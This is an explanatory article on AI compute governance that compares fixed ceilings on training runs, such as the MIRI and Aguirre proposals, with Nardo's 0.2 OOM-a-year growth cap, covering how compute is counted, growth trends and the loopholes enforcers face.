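# Limiting the growth of AI training compute versus fixing a ceiling on it

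## Training compute and the ways of limiting it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers have made their models more capable in large part by increasing it, so people who want to slow AI development often propose limiting it. Some proposals would fix the size of the largest permitted training run. Others would let the limit grow each year, but more slowly than the largest runs grow now. Still others would lower the limit as training methods improve, or raise it only when developers can show that larger models are safe. All of these proposals require a way to count the operations used in a training run.

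### Counting operations

To train a model, a developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. These are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

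Chips rarely reach their rated speed, so a realistic count has four factors:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the rated speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation (the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice). A second method requires no knowledge of the hardware. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which by this formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

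Numbers of this size are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one OOM more than 10^25 FLOP. Growth can also be measured in OOM a year. Growth of 1 OOM a year is tenfold, and growth of 0.2 OOM a year is about 58%, because 10^0.2 is about 1.58.

Definitions of training compute differ on which operations to count. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then train it further (post-training), for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. The EU's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data.

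Events since 2024 favour counting post-training compute as well as pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new post-training methods let OpenAI match a given level of performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. A limit needs to cover both, because a developer limited only in pre-training could move its effort into post-training. Some cases would still be unclear, such as whether a small model's total should include the training compute of a large model that wrote its training data.

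### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier (the most capable models in existence, and the developers that train them) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* expresses the same rate as a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and puts the total increase since 2020 at a factor of about 10,000. Developers achieved this increase by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI had earlier found that the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022.

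The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The estimate dates from September 2025, and a year later Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The figure is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run cost about $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. Data centers have grown too, and Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs every month.

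These estimates are rough. The Grok 4 figure rests largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Where a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch infers training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When compute grows fivefold a year, an error of that size equals about six months of growth. That matters little for a historical chart, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether a particular run had broken a limit.

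Developers of the closed models of 2026 keep most details of training to themselves, and no comparable estimate seems to be public for these models, only hardware counts. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the run for GPT-6 Astra the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). This gives N but not L or U. A rough range can still be worked out from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which calculates that 3.7 million GPUs of the same Nvidia generation would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. At that rate, 100,000 of them would perform about 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times the Grok 4 figure. In 30 days they would perform about 4×10^26, which is less than Grok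 4, so the chip count alone is not enough to determine which model took more compute.

The fivefold growth rate may not last. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't make up the difference with more chips, growth could slow after 2027.

### Why regulators use compute

A regulator can use training compute to act before a dangerous model exists. A developer has to reserve chips, set a schedule and find the money in advance, and anyone with access to those plans can estimate the total compute. Capability can be measured only once there is a model to test, and by then someone could already have stolen or misused it. Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out chips can confirm a customer's usage without learning its trade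 secrets. Because large runs are so expensive, a rule based on compute also affects only a few rich developers and leaves universities and small firms alone.

Limiting training compute is useful only if compute affects what a model can do. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its error in predicting text, show that the error falls smoothly as compute rises. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The article replies that for many tasks only the correct answer is useful. On either view, the compute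 of a planned run is a fair guide to the model's general level but does not reliably predict which particular abilities it will have.

The link between training compute and capability has also weakened among the leading models, and the largest model has often not been the best. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, although OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected this gap to close once developers had learned to apply the new post-training methods at full scale.

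For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do about a risk. Their case for the filter does not fully apply to a limit, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter loses some time on tests and paperwork, while a limit would prevent the model from being trained at all. Anyone who proposes a limit therefore has to argue that compute is a good enough proxy for risk to justify blocking some harmless models, or that no better measure is available before training.

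### Reporting thresholds and limits

Most government compute rules so far are filters of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results for models that used more than 10^26 operations in training. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

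Neither rule forbids a training run of any size. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, all as lawful to train as any smaller model. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes a case below the threshold. The developer used the four-factor formula to estimate that the largest model took 4.6×10^23 FLOP to train. Even at 100% utilisation, the chips could have performed only 7.1×10^23 FLOP, so the stricter duties do not apply. If the estimate had been a hundred times higher, the developer would have had more obligations but could still have trained the model.

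Unlike a reporting threshold, a limit prohibits training runs above it. The two are easy to confuse because both are set in FLOP, sometimes at the same numbers. Any fixed number of FLOP also goes out of date, which is a problem for both. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a reporting threshold in either direction. It could be lowered because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. It could be raised if evidence shows that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or because a growing number of small developers can afford to cross it. The same considerations apply to limits, with more at stake.

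### One formula for the limits

A single expression covers most of the proposals. The most training compute that any model may use in year t is

C_0·g^t

where C_0 is the limit at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which the limit changes each year. With g equal to 1 the limit never moves, and the rule is a fixed ceiling. With g above 1 but below the rate at which compute would grow without any rule, it is a growth cap. With g below 1 the limit falls every year; this is a ratchet, and its purpose is to offset improvements in algorithms. The table starts all three at 5×10^26 FLOP, close to the Grok 4 estimate, and adds the unrestricted trend for comparison. The values of g for the growth cap and the ratchet are only examples.

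| Rule | g | Limit after 1 year (FLOP) | Limit after 3 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | 0.5 | 2.5×10^26 | 6.3×10^25 |
| Fixed ceiling | 1 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
| Growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year | 1.58 | 7.9×10^26 | 2.0×10^27 |
| No limit, recent trend | 5 | 2.5×10^27 | 6.3×10^28 |

After three years, training compute on the unrestricted trend would be 125 times the fixed ceiling and about 31 times the growth cap, while the growth cap would be only four times the ceiling. Even a rule that allows 58% growth a year is therefore a severe restriction compared with the recent trend. The restriction would be milder if unrestricted growth slowed. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If compute for the largest training runs slowed to that pace, it would be about four times the growth cap after three years.

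In the early years, the starting limit C_0 matters as much as the growth rate g. A limit set at ten times the largest current run has no effect until the frontier has grown by 1 OOM, which takes about 17 months at 0.7 OOM a year. A limit set at the current frontier constrains developers immediately, and one set below it bars them from repeating runs they have completed.

Some proposals have no fixed g. Under evidence-based release, the limit stays the same until developers meet a stated safety condition, then rises by a step. The timing depends on the evidence, so nobody can fill in the table's columns in advance.

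All these rules, as defined here, apply to one model at a time. They do not limit the compute that a company uses for experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases, which is most of its research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. A company at its limit could therefore still use most of its hardware to look for better methods.

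Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is set to 1 in a chosen base year and rises as researchers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If efficiency has doubled since the base year, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 2×10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw count of operations, but much harder to measure. The limits in the table apply to the raw count.

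The choice among these designs is mainly about how fast capability may rise and who decides. Under a fixed ceiling, capability can keep rising as fast as better methods allow, without anyone's permission. A growth cap also permits a yearly increase in compute, which its drafters set in advance. A ratchet requires someone to estimate how quickly algorithms are improving, and evidence-based release requires someone to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

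## A fixed ceiling on training runs

A fixed ceiling stays at the same number of FLOP until someone decides to change it, so its drafters choose only the starting level. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and listed strict limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

Only four of the eight name a limit. The others focus on ways to verify an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the lowest ceiling and includes the full text of a draft treaty. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a book-length essay by Aguirre, proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes the same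 ceiling as Aguirre and would route all frontier development through one international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a ceiling between these two levels and a design for a "pause button" on large training runs.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Prohibited speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
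| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The 10^25 entry is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 FLOP as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals and describe it as an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny when a developer exceeded it. That is a filter, although Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as a ban. The firm proposals are therefore at the two ends of the range.

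### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. Under their draft, a coalition headed by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition could let work it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

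The drafters had to guess where to set the ceiling, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that scaling laws don't settle the matter, because they predict a model's errors, which nobody can reliably convert into real-world abilities, and they assume that training methods and data stay the same. The institute compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and concludes that the driver should brake. It also suspects that current models are close to some dangerous abilities, because AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models could give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

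The ceiling also allows for the delay between drafting the agreement and its taking effect. The drafters expected this to take one to two years, and they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the agreement would match what 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP achieved at the time of drafting. That range includes DeepSeek-V3 (3×10^24), a Chinese model that the drafters place near the state of the art as of August 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24). The ceiling is a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but on this estimate developers could still train new models about as good as DeepSeek-V3 when the agreement took effect.

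Measured in compute alone, the ban's threshold is much further below the frontier, at about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. A training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. The drafters cite arms control as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged its signatories to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

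The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. The ban would fail if existing methods could produce a superintelligence with that much compute. If training only becomes dangerous far above the ceiling, the world would give up a great deal of useful AI for nothing.

### A ban at 10^27 FLOP

Aguirre proposes limiting the total compute behind a model's output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s. When he published the essay in March 2025, no trained model had reached 10^27 FLOP. He would first have the US government ask companies to stop any run likely to exceed the limit. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. The United States and China would then negotiate an agreement, with an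 agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee it.

He expects less of his ceiling than the MIRI drafters expect of theirs. He considers a compute limit a blunt tool that can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence but, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to stop AI that could seriously disrupt society. He would address that danger through liability and licensing. Developers would face strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm even without fault, for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Regulators would license powerful models in tiers and require stronger evidence of safety at each higher tier.

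This division of labour explains most of the thousandfold gap. The MIRI ceiling, together with restrictions on research into better algorithms, has to keep general AI at roughly its present level. Aguirre's has to stop only the most extreme systems, because liability and licensing are meant to handle the rest. Neither proposal identifies a jump in danger between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and neither could, because so little is known about how compute relates to risk. A government that trusts its courts and regulators to act in time could therefore accept the higher ceiling, while one that doubts them has reason to set a much lower one.

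### Below the frontier or above it

The largest known training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop new frontier training on the day it took effect. Under the MIRI draft, people could still run models that predate the agreement, however large, and use up to 10^23 FLOP to post-train them. For Grok 4, that would be 0.02% of its original training compute. Companies that already owned large models would therefore keep them, while a newcomer could not lawfully repeat even DeepSeek-V3's training run, which exceeded the ceiling.

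A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP allows unrestricted growth until developers reach it and then stops it completely. A developer whose largest run is 5×10^26 FLOP is one doubling away, or about five months at the recent growth rate. One at 10^25 FLOP could still grow a hundredfold, which would take nearly three years at the same rate. The leader would therefore stop first while its competitors caught up. Eventually they would all have the same maximum training compute and would compete on methods, data and the computation their models use after training.

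A ceiling set above every existing model can also end up below the largest one while governments are still debating it. Aguirre's figure was higher than the training compute of any known model in March 2025. By the rough calculation given earlier, GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded it if its training run lasted more than about ten weeks. In that case, a government that adopted the 2025 figure today would unintentionally impose an immediate stop.

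No government has imposed a ceiling above the frontier, so whether developers would race to one can only be inferred. Frontier developers already expand about as fast as chips, power and money allow, and a ceiling would not give them more of any of these. It would also make the largest clusters less useful for training. At the speeds the MIRI drafters assume, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 117 days. A cluster ten times as large would finish in 12 days, but it could not lawfully train a bigger model. Its owner could still use it for experiments or for serving customers, so the ceiling would weaken the incentive to build it but not remove it.

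Every serious developer would probably use its whole allowance, though. Aguirre expects a company with a fixed compute budget to spend perhaps half on a general model and the rest on making that model very good at a narrower range of tasks. This would be a rational response to a ceiling.

Developers have a stronger incentive to hurry before a low ceiling takes effect. Because the MIRI draft lets people keep their older models, a developer that saw the agreement coming would want to finish the largest possible run first. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the one to two years of lead time the drafters expected would allow a run 5 to 25 times larger than the largest at the start, and nobody could lawfully match it afterwards. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by applying the ban from the date of the announcement. Aguirre's plan comes close to this for runs above 10^27, since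 it starts with an immediate request to stop.

### What counts as one run

A developer could get round any ceiling by splitting a large model's training into several smaller runs, so the limit needs a rule for adding them up. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Aguirre works backwards from the finished model and counts every computation that could have changed it, including the preparation of its data. He stops where a person made a significant change to the material.

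The two rules often allow different totals of training compute. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9×10^26 FLOP and wants to fine-tune it. Aguirre's method leaves 10^26 FLOP under his ceiling for all later training, however many stages it takes. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for each post-training run, which according to its commentary is meant for models that predate the agreement. Read literally, this limit would let a developer train the same old model repeatedly, using just under 10^23 FLOP each time. The approval procedure prevents this, because inspectors would see every run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse the next one. But a developer would avoid inspection by keeping each run below 10^22 FLOP. Ten such runs would add up to about 10^23 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about ten weeks.

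Both definitions include reinforcement learning, but a regulator would have to be careful about which operations to count. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer then adjusts the parameters. While the model is writing its attempts, the chips do the same work as when the model answers a customer. A rule that covered only the adjustments would miss the operations used to write the attempts. Aguirre's method includes them because the attempts affect the finished model, and the MIRI definition covers them if inspectors treat the whole cycle as one process.

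The two rules differ more sharply on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If a large model is trained with 8×10^26 FLOP and a small one is trained on its answers with 10^25, Aguirre adds the two, so the small model's total is at least 8.1×10^26. This closes an obvious loophole but has the odd result that no one could lawfully distill a model trained with exactly 10^27 FLOP, even into one small enough to run on a laptop. The MIRI draft counts only the new run, so a new model trained with 9×10^23 FLOP could learn from an older one that took 5×10^26 and still be under the ceiling. Here too the draft depends on inspectors, who would examine the training data and allow only techniques from an approved list.

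Synthetic data raises the same problem when a larger model writes it. Aguirre's stopping point then matters, because a company could pay people to edit machine-written text and argue that their changes were significant enough to end the count. Text from the open web would be even harder to account for, since a developer often can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

The definitions also differ on failed experiments. Aguirre leaves out trial models that people have looked at and discarded. The MIRI definition includes large searches for the best training settings when these update a model's parameters. If a developer trained ten versions with 2×10^23 FLOP each and kept the best, Aguirre would count 2×10^23 FLOP, while under the MIRI definition the whole search could count as 2×10^24, twice the permitted amount.

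The number format also matters, because chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't reduce its total by switching to shorter numbers.

Auditors would need records to apply any of these rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design in which a secure processor attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting parameters and add up the amounts. The hardware for this doesn't exist yet and would take several years to develop. Simple counters on individual chips could be ready sooner, but a developer could evade them by spreading a large run over many chips and keeping each one under its cap.

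### Compute used after training

A training ceiling also does not limit inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. A model that reasons at length or makes many attempts at a problem can often solve harder problems, so its abilities can grow while its training compute stays the same. *Beyond the threshold*, a forum post on compute rules, objects that a model might stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and still become as risky as one above it, through inference compute or a more efficient design.

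MIRI's answer is to stop early, before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, so that governments don't have to police how people run models. Scher and colleagues accept that once such a model existed, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. They saw OpenAI's o-series, whose models improve when given more inference compute, as an early sign of trouble. In November 2025 they still thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. The longer adoption takes, the weaker this answer becomes, because the agreement lets people keep using every model trained before it starts. The agreement's definition of the methods behind frontier models also leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompting.

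Aguirre limits inference directly. His cap of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation that goes into a single output, including both training the model and running it to produce that output. A model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP would have 10^26 left for any one answer. At his maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, it could run for about eleven and a half days to produce that answer.

The speed limit is high, equal to the full rated speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B could generate some 120 million tokens a second without exceeding the limit. The rule would matter for a single enormous system, and it treats connected models as one system so that a developer can't avoid it by linking many small ones. But it doesn't limit how many separate copies a company may run, so a thousand copies working independently on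 different problems would all comply.

Miotti and colleagues set their speed limit ten times lower, at 10^19 FLOP/s. If that limit also applied to training clusters, it would restrict training more tightly than their ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, because a run at full permitted speed would take more than three years to reach the ceiling.

### The case for a fixed number

A fixed ceiling is a single number, so it is easy to state and hard to misread. Scher and colleagues note that arms-control treaties often use numerical caps because they avoid disputes over the meaning of words. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for instance, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A developer is unlikely to break a fixed ceiling on training compute by accident and can plan its spending years ahead. A chip maker could also build the same limit into every chip.

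Many of these advantages would also apply to a limit that rose on a published timetable, since anyone could look up the number for a given year. But a fixed ceiling avoids negotiation over the timetable. Governments have to agree on one figure, and afterwards no company can lobby for a slightly faster rate of increase. The proposals allow the ceiling to be changed, but not automatically. If governments later quarrel or lose interest, the ceiling stays in place, whereas a scheduled increase would go ahead.

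Inspectors can check declared runs with the same methods at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^27, but a lower ceiling makes hidden violations harder to catch because a much smaller secret site can break the rule. The MIRI drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The table applies that rate to larger sites and describes how visible each would be, drawing mostly on Koopmanschap and Barten.

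| H100s at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Probably can't be monitored reliably |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Difficult to conceal |

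To enforce a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, governments would mainly have to find sites with tens of thousands of chips. For a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to find sites with a few hundred. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips. That figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that sites above that size could escape notice if their owners hid them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

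The Machine Intelligence Research Institute knew that a higher ceiling would be easier to monitor but gave this little weight. To compensate for the harder monitoring, its draft requires owners to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities within 120 days. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP therefore requires governments to find and register almost all the world's AI chips, including those in small clusters that look like ordinary computer rooms from outside.

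## A cap on the growth of training compute

A growth cap replaces a fixed ceiling with a limit that rises on a schedule. The clearest statement of one is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), published on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed that humanity keep growth in training-run compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050, which is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Nardo credited the figure to a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. Nardo read Epoch AI's charts as showing actual growth of about 0.5 OOM a year at the time.

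### The 0.2 OOM target

Under the target, no model may exceed this limit in a given year:

log10(limit in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The 24 is the exponent in 10^24 FLOP, Nardo's approximate figure for the largest runs of 2022. In the general expression C_0·g^t, C_0 is 10^24, g is 1.58 and t is the number of years since 2022. For 2026 the formula gives an exponent of 24.8, or 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The limit rises a hundredfold every decade and reaches about 4×10^29 FLOP in 2050.

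Solving the formula for the year gives the date on which a model of a given size would first be lawful:

year = 2022 + (log10(training compute) − 24) / 0.2

| Training run | FLOP | Lawful from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10^24 | May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5×10^24 | Mid-2025 |
| GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1×10^25 | August 2028 |
| GPT-4, Nardo's figure | 2.8×10^25 | March 2029 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | November 2029 |
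| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | Mid-2035 |
| Aguirre's proposed ceiling | 10^27 | January 2037 |

These dates assume that the limit rises continuously. Nardo also lists one limit for each calendar year. Under those limits, a run the size of GPT-4 would not be allowed until 2030, because the 2029 limit is only 2.5×10^25 FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4 would not be allowed until 2036.

Nardo counts compute much as Aguirre does. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, and the total for a system built from several models is the sum of theirs. Nardo would also adjust the count when better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, so the limit would tighten as algorithms improve.

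Nardo based the proposal on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, which gave governments, companies and campaigners a measurable goal they could share while disagreeing about policies and even about reasons. Nardo wanted a number that would do the same for AI, and so named no enforcement method and left open exactly how to measure growth. The AI target would be easier to apply in one respect, because it limits each model separately and a government could copy it into law without negotiating shares. Global temperature depends on everyone's combined emissions, so governments that accept 2°C still have to divide the permitted emissions among themselves. The AI target would be harder to check, though, because climate scientists publish temperature records, while AI developers mostly keep their training compute secret.

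Nardo described the target as an effective moratorium on models beyond GPT-4 until 2029. Nardo argued that people would lose little by waiting, because the economy takes five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT and they could spend that time benefiting from the models they already had. The claim that slow growth would do little harm depends on this five-to-ten-year estimate, but Nardo offers no measurements to support it. The wording is also a problem. If no model above the limit may exist, then GPT-4 itself was unlawful, yet the argument assumes that people go on using it. A law based on the target would need an exemption for existing models, like the one in the MIRI draft.

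### The anchor date

A growth cap needs a starting level as well as a rate. If that level is the largest run on the day the parties reach agreement, every developer that wants a looser limit gains by delaying the talks. In a year of delay, the largest run grows by 0.7 OOM at the recent rate, while the cap would have allowed 0.2. The delay therefore raises the whole path by 0.5 OOM, making the limit in every later year 3.2 times what it would have been. Under the cap, that much growth would take two and a half years.

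To remove this incentive, Nardo backdated the start to 1 January 2022, 15 months before the proposal, and called it the Schelling date. (A Schelling point is an option people settle on without negotiating, because it stands out.) 1 January 2022 does not obviously stand out more than the same day in 2021 or 2023, and the choice matters a great deal. Each path in the table grows at 0.2 OOM a year.

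| Starting level | Limit in 2026 (FLOP) | Limit in 2030 (FLOP) | Permits 5×10^26 FLOP from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 in 2022 (Nardo) | 6.3×10^24 | 4.0×10^25 | Mid-2035 |
| 2.1×10^25 in 2023 (GPT-4) | 8.4×10^25 | 5.3×10^26 | Late 2029 |
| 5×10^26 in 2025 (Grok 4) | 7.9×10^26 | 5.0×10^27 | The start |

Moving the anchor from 2022 to 2025 makes the limit about 126 times higher in every year. Raising the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.7 OOM per year would take more than four years to make as much difference. Negotiators who debated the rate first and left the anchor for later would therefore be postponing the more important decision.

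Backdating also has a drawback, which grows the longer governments take to act. When Nardo wrote, GPT-4 exceeded that year's limit about 13-fold on Epoch AI's estimate, and a developer would have had to wait a little over five years to train a model of the same size. Grok 4 exceeds the 2026 limit 79-fold, and the wait is now almost nine years. A government that adopted the target today with its original anchor would therefore stop frontier training for most of a decade. Because the 2026 limit is only six times the MIRI ceiling, the growth cap would work like a low fixed ceiling during those years. Slow growth without the long stop requires a recent anchor. Governments could then fix the starting level on the day they announce talks, which would at least remove the incentive to prolong them.

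### Choosing the rate

Nardo says 0.2 OOM a year is roughly the growth rate of machine learning before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current boom in neural networks, and slightly faster than hardware improves. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years (Moore's law), or 41% a year. The number of calculations a computer can do per unit of energy has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, or 31% a year.

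A good reason to let the cap grow slightly faster than hardware improves is that this keeps the largest permitted run expensive. If the cap grows by r OOM a year and the amount of computing that a dollar buys grows by h, the cost of that run changes by a factor of 10^(r − h) a year. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, h is about 0.15. Under a fixed ceiling, r is zero and the cost halves every two years. The Grok 4 run cost about $490 million, so after ten years anyone with about $15 million could afford one of the same size. With r at 0.2, the cost rises by about 12% a year, and after ten years the largest permitted run costs about $1.5 billion. Only rich developers could afford it, as now, and a regulator would have about as many of them to watch. The number of chips a violator would have to hide also falls steadily under a fixed ceiling, but it stays roughly level under a cap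 that keeps pace with chip speed.

A longer-term argument leads to a similar rate. Training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved because developers have spent more on each run, and spending can't keep multiplying every year. Eventually training will take as large a share of the world's computing as anyone is willing to pay for, and after that it can grow only about as fast as hardware does. A cap just above hardware growth starts this slower growth earlier but still lets training gradually approach that share, whereas a cap exactly equal to hardware growth would keep training permanently below it.

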